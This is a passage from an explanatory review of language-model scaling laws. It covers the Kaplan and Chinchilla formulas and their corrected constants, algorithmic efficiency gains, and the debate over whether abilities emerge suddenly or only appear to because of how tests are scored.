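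A better test would fine-tune the model on increasing numbers of examples and record how the score changes. If a few hundred examples produce most of the gain, the model probably had the ability already. If the score climbs slowly over 100,000, the model is probably learning much of the ability from the labels. Taking the training examples from a different dataset than the test questions also helps, so that the score doesn't rise just because the model has learned one dataset's labelling habits. LoRA makes such tests practical for any model with public weights. For other models, outsiders depend on whatever fine-tuning access the company provides.

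## Scaling laws for pretraining loss

Loss falls smoothly as a model's size, training text and compute grow. Scaling laws describe this relationship accurately enough that researchers can estimate a large model's loss from the losses of much smaller models, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.

### The first power laws

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks on portions of a dataset, roughly doubling the amount of data each time and searching for the best model size at each step. In all four areas they tested (translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition), error followed a power law: it was proportional to the amount of data raised to a fixed negative power. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent.

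When LSTM-type models were trained to predict words on 0.1% to 40% of a billion-word dataset, their loss fell as a power of the dataset size, with an exponent of about −0.066. Doubling the text cut the loss by only 4.4%. If that trend continued, halving the loss would take nearly 40,000 times as much text. Earlier theory had suggested an exponent of −0.5 or −1, and at −0.5, halving the loss would take only four times as much. Speech recognition and image classification improved much faster with data, with exponents of about −0.3.

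The straight line can hold only over a middle range of dataset sizes. A model trained on very little data does no better than guessing. With enough data, its loss should reach a floor set by mislabelled examples and by whatever is unpredictable in the task, though Hestness and colleagues had not reached that floor on any real task.

They also found that changing the network moved the line up or down without changing its slope, but they had compared only recurrent networks for language modelling. The later experiments with LSTMs and transformers produced different slopes, so a forecaster can't assume that the slope will stay the same for designs researchers haven't yet invented.

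### Size, data and compute in one framework

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues extended this work to transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and their datasets between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They fitted a separate law for each resource, which applies when the other two are not holding the model back:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076} \quad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095} \quad L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

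$N$ is the number of parameters (excluding the tables that turn tokens into vectors), $D$ is the number of tokens, and $C$ is the compute in petaflop-days, each equal to $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ operations. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or 0.95. Using ten times the compute, divided well between model size and data, reduces the loss by 11%. The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude. Loss on books and Wikipedia, which the models had not trained on, fell in parallel with loss on the training distribution.

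Kaplan and colleagues knew that their laws would eventually fail, because the formulas let the loss fall to zero and no model can predict text perfectly. They also found that their equations contradicted each other at around 10,000 petaflop-days, where the compute law predicted a lower loss than the data law allowed. They thought this estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

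"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended spending most new compute on larger models. Under its recommendation, a company with 100 times the compute should make its model about 29 times larger but train it on only 3.5 times as much text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, 60% more than GPT-3, but was trained on the same number of tokens, 300 billion.

### The Chinchilla formula

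A DeepMind team tested this advice with larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division of compute in three ways:

1. They trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute.
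2. They fixed nine compute budgets, from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations, and trained models of many sizes on each. A model that is too small can't represent enough, and one that is too large uses up the budget before it has read enough text, so the best size is somewhere in between.
3. They fitted a single formula to the final losses of all the runs:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

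$L$ is the loss per token, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term, $A/N^\alpha$, is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third, $B/D^\beta$, is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. $A$ and $B$ set the sizes of these terms, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens.

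All three methods implied that size and data should grow at about the same rate. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times as much text (1.4 trillion tokens). The run used nearly 200 times as much compute as the largest of the nine budgets. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on every type of text in a large evaluation collection, and did better on most tasks. This is good evidence for the advice, although it is only one comparison at that scale.

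### An error in the published constants

The formula became popular because anyone could put numbers into it, but the published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 runs from a graph, using the position of each dot to get the model's size and compute, and its colour to get the loss. They then fitted the same formula again:

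| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| $\beta$ | 0.285 | 0.366 |

Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that their fit was off mainly because their fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped before finding the best fit. The paper also rounded $\beta$ to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

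The original constants had already looked suspect because they implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The confidence intervals were also so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. With the corrected constants, the formula also gives about 20 tokens per parameter. The error therefore didn't affect the main advice, but it did affect extrapolations from the formula.

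### How little the loss changes

Here is the corrected formula for a model of Chinchilla's size, and for one with ten times the parameters and ten times the text:

| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| $A/N^{\alpha}$ | 0.082 | 0.037 |
| $B/D^{\beta}$ | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Loss | 1.974 | 1.886 |
| Perplexity | 7.2 | 6.6 |

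The second model takes 100 times as much compute, and its loss is only 0.088 lower, a fall of about 4%. But most of the loss is the $E$ term, which no amount of training can remove. The avoidable part above $E$ falls by more than half, from 0.157 to 0.069.

A model's estimated distance from the floor depends on the estimate of $E$, which nobody can measure directly. With the original constants, the smaller model would be 0.23 above the floor instead of 0.16, and the hundredfold increase in compute would reduce its loss by 0.115. The two versions of the formula fit many of the same runs, but their predictions of how much the next hundredfold increase in compute would reduce loss differ by about 30%.

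### Why the advice on model size changed

Both teams found that the best model size grows as a power of compute, but they disagree about the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues estimated 0.73, which means that ten times the compute calls for a model about 5.4 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.5, which makes the increase only 3.2 times. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained a model of about the best size under each law, using $10^{21}$ operations. The 2.8-billion-parameter model based on their own law did better than the 4.7-billion-parameter model based on Kaplan's.

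Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. Training usually works best if the learning rate falls towards the end, but Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so a short run ended before its learning rate had fallen much. This was a reasonable guess, but it turned out to be mostly wrong. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced something close to the older result and then changed the method one step at a time, using more than 900 training runs:

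| Method, with each change added to the last | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 method | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the final layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the fall in learning rate to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the training settings for each size, with no fall in learning rate | 0.50 |

(The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had adjusted their raw estimate of 0.88 to allow for batch size.)

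The final layer, which produces the probabilities for the next token, uses a large share of the compute in a small model and very little in a large one. In the 2020 experiments, the learning rate rose over about the first 1.6 billion tokens of training, a period called warmup. Some of the small models should have trained on fewer tokens than that in total. The batches were also so large that the most efficient small models would have trained for only a few hundred steps.

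All three problems were worst for small models, so they changed the slope of the fitted line. An error that affected every size equally would have shifted the line without doing much harm, but the wrong slope led to a large mistake when companies extrapolated to models 100 times bigger. The 2020 fits looked excellent on a graph, so a good fit at small scale did not guarantee the right slope.

### Growth in compute and growth in efficiency

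A scaling law describes one training recipe. Loss also falls when researchers find a better recipe, and forecasters usually express this as the reduction in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the rate from 231 published models, dating from 2012 to 2023, that researchers had tested on three standard collections of text. They started with the Chinchilla formula and replaced $N$ with an effective size that grows over time,

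$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g(Y - Y_0)}$$

where $Y$ is the year of publication, $Y_0$ is a reference year and $g$ is the rate of improvement. They did the same for $D$, with its own rate. If a 2020 model has a lower loss than a 2015 model with the same size and data, the fit attributes the difference to better methods.

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of this model and concluded that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a range of roughly 2 to 22 months. That is a 2.8-fold efficiency improvement per year, with a range of 64-fold to 1.5-fold, though they doubt the fastest rates. Their preferred version gives a halving time of 6.1 months, compared with 8.4 in an earlier draft.

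Over the nine years to 2023, a halving time of about eight months compounds to an efficiency gain of around 22,000 times. Training compute grew about a million times over the same period, so it contributed more. But no pair of models in the data shows a gain close to 22,000 times, and newer methods usually appeared in larger models, so a statistical fit cannot easily separate the effect of methods from that of model size. The fit also counts better training text as better methods.

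Gundlach and colleagues looked for the individual improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. At small scale, they could account for less than a factor of 100. Most of the rest depended on scale and came mainly from the switch to transformers. Following the Chinchilla rule for model size contributed another factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute budgets. Efficiency gains would then be partly a result of growth in compute. A forecaster who expects efficiency to keep improving at its old rate after spending on compute levels off may be counting on gains that appear only when models get bigger.

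The cost of matching GPT-2's test scores fell about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on GPT-2 in 2019. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who matched its average score on 22 tests for about $73 in January 2026. The reduction reflects cheaper hardware as well as more efficient training. The original run took 5,376 chip-hours and the new one took 24, but a 2026 chip does much more in an hour. The comparison also uses test scores instead of loss, and a training recipe can improve the scores more than the loss if its text resembles the tests.

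### When fresh text runs short

Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing training text as fast as model size, which made the supply of text a much bigger concern. They estimated that a model with 1 trillion parameters should train on 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters on 216 trillion. Their training collection for Chinchilla held roughly 2.4 trillion tokens, judging by how many times the training run went through each part.

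Making the model larger is a poor substitute for more text. Under the corrected formula, an infinitely large model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.892, slightly higher than that of the 700-billion-parameter model in the table above, which trained on ten times as much text.

A company can also repeat the text it has, but the formula has no term for repetition. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to runs that used less than one full pass through the data, so it counts a repeated token as new. The T5 experiments suggest that this error is small after a few dozen passes and large after thousands.

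Companies often use more text than the 20-to-1 ratio calls for, because the ratio minimises loss for a given training budget without counting the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers deliberately train small models far beyond the ratio to make them cheap to use. According to the formula, a 35-billion-parameter model could match the loss of the 70-billion-parameter one if it were trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens. Training it would take 30% more compute, but processing each token afterwards would take about half as much. The extra training makes sense for a popular product, but it uses up text faster.

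### Whether the formula still fits

Recent work mostly supports the advice to increase model size and training data together. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the key results hold despite sizeable changes to the underlying data. Besiroglu and colleagues mention other teams that found model size and data should grow roughly in proportion, although one found that the best number of tokens per parameter was lower with higher-quality text.

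The exact shape of the formula is less certain. In the Chinchilla formula, the penalties for limited size and limited data add up, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had also fitted a version in which the two interact. *Skaling* (2026) combines the two approaches. The Chinchilla and combined formulas fit one large set of training runs almost equally well, explaining 99.5% and 99.8% of the variation in loss. But the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times that of the combined formula when predicting models larger than those used in the fit, and about twice as large when predicting bigger datasets. For the most distant predictions, the two did about equally well when fitted to the full set, but the Chinchilla formula's error was six times larger when both were fitted to a limited selection of the runs. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) links this kind of problem to the Rashomon effect in statistics,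 in which many different models fit the same data almost equally well.

Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that their results curved slightly at high compute, where the best models were a little smaller than a straight-line fit would give. They left this curve out of their formula. The omission could matter a lot for a run 10,000 times larger than the ones in the fit, though it matters little for one ten times larger.

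A scaling law applies only to the training recipe and type of text it was fitted to, even if the fit is perfect. Its constants change with the training text and how the developer splits it into tokens, so 1.82 for $E$ is not a property of language in general. When loss falls faster than a scaling law predicts, as OpenAI's has since early 2026, the company may have found a better recipe, and the law may still hold for the old one.

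### From loss to abilities

A scaling law predicts a model's average loss, but not what the model can do. Kaplan and colleagues compared loss to the size of an economy, which can grow steadily for decades without showing which technologies drive the growth.

Models with similar pretraining losses can have quite different test scores, as Gopher and Chinchilla show. The corrected formula gives a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, a gap of 0.026. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher answered 60.0% correctly and Chinchilla 67.6%. A better optimiser and a slightly different way of dividing text into tokens may explain some of this improvement. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects but worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. A forecaster who had known both losses in advance could have guessed that Chinchilla would do better overall, but could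 not have guessed how much better, or that it would do worse at formal logic.

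## Abilities that appear suddenly as models grow

As models grow, their average loss can fall smoothly while their score on a particular task stays near zero and then rises steeply. Researchers agree that many published scores follow this pattern, but disagree about whether the models' abilities change that abruptly or the scoring hides gradual progress. If the abilities do change abruptly, tests on current models are of little help in predicting what the next one will be able to do.

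### Predictable loss and unpredictable skills

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) uses GPT-3's arithmetic to show how suddenly an ability can appear as models grow. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version was correct 8% of the time, and the largest, with 175 billion, was correct 80% of the time. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, small versions of Gopher scored under 30% and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%.

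Loss is an average over many tasks, which makes it easier to predict than performance on any one of them. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season. They also pointed out that people can type anything into a language model, so its developer may not learn of an ability until someone happens to ask for it.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the pattern its usual definition. They call an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. In practice, they looked for scores that stayed near chance up to some scale and then rose well above it. They collected examples from five families of models: GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla, and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. Here are three of them, with the increase in training compute between the last model near chance and the first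 one clearly above it:

| Task | Family | Near chance | Above chance | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 1.9 times |
| MMLU: exam questions | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 43 times |
| WiC: same sense of a word? | PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion | 8.7 times |

The last column matters because Wei and colleagues had no Gopher model between 7 and 280 billion parameters. The published results therefore don't show whether the score jumped somewhere in that range or climbed steadily through it.

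GPT-3 scored no better than guessing on WiC. Brown and colleagues suspected its left-to-right design or its training objective, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM, which kept the left-to-right design, used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3 and did better than chance. This showed that the design wasn't the reason scores had stayed flat up to the largest model then available.

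### How common the pattern was on BIG-bench

BIG-bench is a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers, and it gives some idea of how often scores behave this way. Two of the co-authors of Wei and colleagues' paper sorted 210 of its tasks by hand. Counting the tasks in their lists gives:

| Pattern as models grew | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth improvement | 58 | 28% |
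| Near chance, then well above it | 67 | 32% |
| No model better than chance | 45 | 21% |
| Worse in larger models | 5 | 2% |
| Other, such as no relation to size or too few questions | 35 | 17% |

Sudden improvement was therefore slightly more common than smooth improvement, although the tasks were sorted by judgement, with no fixed cut-off for "near chance". The kind of task was a poor predictor of the pattern. A fairly small share of the tasks labelled as arithmetic improved suddenly, even though some of the earliest examples of sudden improvement came from arithmetic.

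GPT-3 or LaMDA was the first to beat chance on 25 of the 67 tasks, and PaLM was the first on the other 42. On 14 of those 42, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while the largest LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not, although both were larger and were trained with more compute. Wei and colleagues suggested that PaLM had better training text, with more code and more languages. The size at which an ability appears therefore depends on the model family and can fall as training improves.

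### The objection that the metric creates the jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, and errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is $p^{10}$.

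| Accuracy per token | Average wrong tokens out of ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Between the first two rows, the model eliminates more than half its errors, but its score rises only from about zero to 11%. Between the last two rows, the model goes from an average of one wrong token to almost none, and its score rises from 35% to 90%. Accuracy per token could have improved steadily throughout.

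The same arithmetic makes GPT-3's improvement at addition look much less sudden. If we treat each sum as three independent digits, per-digit accuracies of 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93 would produce scores of 1%, 8% and 80%. The last increase in per-digit accuracy is still large, but the model also grew 13-fold over that step.

Errors in real answers aren't independent, so Schaeffer and colleagues checked the idea on the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted how many tokens were wrong instead of requiring a perfect answer, the jumps became gradual improvements. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. A small test can easily miss this, because a model that gets one question in 1,000 right will score zero on about 90% of 100-question tests.

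Schaeffer and colleagues relied on published results for other model families because those models weren't open to the public. More than 92% of the jumps that researchers had marked on BIG-bench appeared under just two metrics: exact match, and multiple-choice grading that gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used those metrics. The experiment with LaMDA is more convincing. The jumps in its scores on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same outputs with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

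Schaeffer and colleagues also created apparent jumps deliberately. Networks that classified handwritten characters improved gradually with size, but appeared to gain the ability suddenly when they had to classify several characters correctly in a row to get any credit. The researchers concluded that some of the reported cases of emergence were artefacts, but not that emergence never happens.

### Why gentler metrics don't settle the question

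People often need a task done exactly right. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. The longer the task, the more a small gain in the accuracy of each step can raise the rate of exact success. In a task of 100 steps, raising the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the success rate for the whole task from 37% to 90%. If exact scoring explains the jump, users will still see the ability arrive suddenly, but a forecaster who tracks the accuracy of individual steps can see it coming. Newer methods can also get a signal from models that score near zero. For example, *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gave models part of the solution.

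Some jumps also seem to remain under a different metric. Wei and colleagues rescored three BIG-bench tasks with metrics that give partial credit for overlap with the right answer, such as BLEU, and still saw jumps. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that BLEU also changes sharply when the per-token error rate changes slightly.

The multiple-choice tasks are a better case. Wei and colleagues found that the loss on the right answers improved well before accuracy did. The average log probability of the wrong answers rose as well, and the log probabilities of right and wrong answers separated only at the scale where accuracy rose. Larger models were giving less extreme probabilities, which lowers the loss even if they can't yet tell right answers from wrong ones. The early improvement in loss therefore doesn't necessarily support the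 objection.

Smooth improvement on a continuous metric such as cross-entropy loss can show a model becoming less overconfident instead of more knowledgeable. For example, a model that knows nothing about a set of two-option questions might put 99% on one option at random. Its loss is 0.01 when it is right and 4.61 when it is wrong, and since each happens half the time, the average is 2.31. An equally ignorant model that gives each option 50% has a loss of 0.69, which is 70% lower, but it is also right only half the time.

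*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, attributes some reported cases of sudden abilities to the metric used. But it notes that researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in the loss on individual examples within a single training run.

### Thresholds in loss instead of size

PaLM's lead over larger models suggests that parameter count is the wrong measure to plot scores against. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted scores against pretraining loss instead. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them on 12 datasets about every 43 billion tokens.

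Models of different sizes scored about the same when they had the same loss. On eight datasets, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. These were MMLU, a Chinese exam set called C-Eval, and math word problems in English (GSM8K) and Chinese (a translation of GSM8K).

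Du and colleagues then scored the exam datasets with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, as it had for LaMDA. But assigning 25% to each of four options gives a Brier score of 0.75 whichever option is correct, and the models did no better than that until their loss fell below 2.2. The smooth Brier curves that Schaeffer and colleagues found for LaMDA may partly reflect the same effect. Du and colleagues did not repeat the check on the word problems, where one wrong step can make the final answer wrong, so the objection about harsh metrics still applies there.

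Their definition of emergence replaces size with loss. If $L$ is the pretraining loss and $\eta$ the threshold, then

$$\text{score above chance} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $f$ rises as $L$ falls. Given a scaling law such as the Chinchilla formula, a threshold in loss implies a threshold in size, and the required size is smaller if the model trains on more text. This may be part of the reason that the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat GPT-3 on those 14 tasks, since it had trained on 780 billion tokens and GPT-3 on 300 billion.

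This improves forecasting, because loss is much easier to predict than a task score. But the 2.2 figure, like the constants in a scaling law, can't be applied to another company's models. More importantly, Du and colleagues found the threshold only because some of their models had crossed it. Their 28 smaller models, trained on at most 500 billion tokens, scored near chance on all four datasets, and nobody could have predicted the threshold from those scores.

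### The role of chance in training

Training starts from random weights and takes the text in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, and researchers usually train each model size with only one seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead used 200 seeds for each size. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

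At many sizes, some runs mostly succeeded and the others mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew. Suppose a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 0%, and that 20%, 50% and 80% of runs succeed at three increasing sizes. The average score then rises steadily from 18% to 45% to 72%. But someone who trained only one model per size would probably see a score of 0% at the smallest size and 90% at the largest, and could easily report a sudden jump between them.

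There was also a real threshold, since no run did well until the network had three layers, or two attention heads per layer when Zhao and colleagues varied the width instead. But the network had to be well above this minimum size before most runs succeeded. Researchers who test only a single series of models can therefore badly overestimate how large a model has to be to learn something.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure, so they were not an artefact of exact-match scoring.

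Repeating this with large models would cost too much, so they approximated it by taking Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, randomising its last attention layer and its output layer, and retraining it 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the text, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter version split into two groups. One group scored close to zero because it didn't answer in the required format, and the other scored 25% or more. All the runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored around the guessing level or above. The split remained when they measured loss on MMLU, whereas pretraining loss varied smoothly from run to run.

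The sudden gain in this experiment was mainly in the ability to answer a multiple-choice question in the right form, which is much less impressive than knowledge of 57 subjects. This may not explain every jump on MMLU, because Du and colleagues' models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar format. The researchers think MMLU's threshold comes from the difficulty of its questions.

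Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models as new abilities appeared during training. They used Pythia, an open family of models with copies saved throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied from seed to seed. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then shot up between one saved copy and the next.

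At the same moment, certain attention heads stopped spreading their weight evenly and began focusing on the tokens needed for copying. Baherwani and colleagues tested whether this caused the improvement by inserting the later attention patterns into the earlier copy of the model and changing nothing else. Replacing the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the gain. This is good evidence that the change was real, at least for simple skills in small models.

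*PolyPythias* (2025), however, reports that performance across fifty training runs was largely stable and followed predictable scaling laws. The two findings are compatible because Baherwani and colleagues tested individual prompts, while a benchmark averages over many questions, some of which a given model learns to answer early and others late. Forecasting a broad average is therefore safer than forecasting one skill. A forecaster interested in one skill could train several small models with different seeds, since a few early successes would suggest that larger models will learn it reliably.

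### Scores that fall with size

Larger models do worse on some tasks, a pattern called inverse scaling and studied in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). A well-known example is TruthfulQA, which tests whether models answer truthfully, using questions chosen to be hard for GPT-3 models. Larger GPT-3 models repeated human falsehoods more often than smaller ones, presumably because models that predict text better also reproduce common misconceptions better.

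Later results did not repeat the pattern. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, small Gopher models did no better than chance, but the 280-billion-parameter model scored more than 20% above it. This is limited evidence of a reversal because Gopher belonged to a different model family, the format had changed, and Gopher had not been used to select the questions. On BIG-bench's version of the test, models did better than chance, but their scores had no clear relation to size. The trend therefore depended heavily on the models and the format.

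Instruction tuning is a clearer example of an effect that reverses with scale, because within a single model family, FLAN, it hurt the small models and helped the large ones. The smallest FLAN model that benefited had 68 billion parameters, but that threshold was not fixed, since other researchers soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design.

Four of the five BIG-bench tasks on which larger models did worse measure social bias. Wei and colleagues note that on one set of questions about social groups, larger models can be more biased when the context is ambiguous. Making models larger won't necessarily fix this, because predicting human text accurately includes predicting the stereotypes in it.

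The average score can also fall because of chance in training. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that at some sizes the average fell as models grew because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. With only one run per size, larger models would seem to have lost the ability.

Irregular trends are common, at least in small models. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, performance fell, reversed direction, jumped, was noisy or showed no trend. They also found that the details of a test can change the pattern. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell with scale in one study but improved smoothly in another, where the models were trained differently and the questions had more answer choices.

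### The quantization model

If individual skills do appear abruptly, it may seem odd that loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offered an explanation in which the smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps. It rests on three assumptions:

1. Predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a given one or it hasn't.
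2. Some are more useful than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. Larger models get further down the list.
3. How often each skill is useful follows a power law. A few are needed constantly, and a very large number are needed rarely.

Suppose the frequency of the $k$-th skill is proportional to $1/k^2$. The first skill is then needed for 61% of predictions, the second for 15%, the third for 7%, and the hundredth for 0.006%. Suppose also that each prediction needs one skill, and that learning it lowers the loss on those predictions by 1. A model that has learned the first $n$ skills still has an avoidable loss equal to the combined frequency $p_k$ of all the skills it lacks:

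$$\text{avoidable loss} = \sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} p_k \approx \frac{0.61}{n}$$

| Skills learned | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.0060 |
| 1,000 | 0.00061 |

Beyond the first few skills, learning ten times as many divides the avoidable loss by about ten, which is a power law. Learning the hundredth skill greatly improves the predictions that need it, but lowers the average loss by only 0.00006.

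More generally, if the frequencies fall as $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, the avoidable loss falls as $n^{-\alpha}$. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills is proportional to the model's size, so the avoidable loss also falls as a power of size. Real exponents are much smaller than the one in this example. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for Pythia. With that exponent, learning ten times as many skills would reduce the avoidable loss by only 17%.

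The model also explains why some BIG-bench tasks improve suddenly and others gradually. A task will improve suddenly if it depends on one skill, or on several close together in the list, and gradually if it draws on skills spread along the whole list.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks. Each subtask is to determine whether a particular set of three bits, out of 100, contains an odd number of ones. The frequencies of the subtasks follow a power law. Small networks learned the subtasks abruptly and roughly in order of frequency, while the total loss fell smoothly as a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the dataset was built to satisfy the assumptions.

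The evidence from real language is much weaker. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest this is because most predictions use several skills, though they acknowledge that gradual learning may be a simpler explanation. They had only one training run per size, so some of the sharp drops could also be due to chance.

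They then tried to identify the skills. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those for which training would adjust the weights in similar directions. Many groups made sense, such as one containing predictions of the next number in a sequence. If the theory is right, the sizes of the groups should fall with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured value was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result fits the theory but would also fit quite different ones.

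A stricter test compares the exponents for size and data. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, and the exponent for size is $\alpha$, the exponent for data should be $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which is always smaller. Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.076 for size, which implies 0.071 for data, but they measured 0.095. The gap is larger with the corrected Chinchilla constants, which give 0.366 for data when the theory implies 0.258. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar problem with training time. The theory predicts the exponent for size well but usually underestimates the exponent for the number of training steps. The paper proposes an alternative, the Domino model, in which these two exponents are equal, and finds it closer to published results.

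Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast a new ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. Nobody can yet do this for a large model, because that requires a list of the skills and their frequencies, and the grouping method has produced only a rough list for a model with 19 million parameters. The theory also treats skills as independent. If some skills build on others, as Michaud and colleagues think likely, a common skill could still appear late because it depends on a rare one.

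## Tests of predicting task scores in advance

Several teams have tried to predict a large model's test scores from the results of smaller or weaker models, and then checked the predictions against the real scores. In most of these studies, the large model already existed, and the researchers set its scores aside while they fitted a formula to the other models' results. This is weaker evidence than a forecast registered before training finishes, because researchers who already have the real scores can try several formulas and report the one that worked.

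### From compute to loss, and from loss to a score

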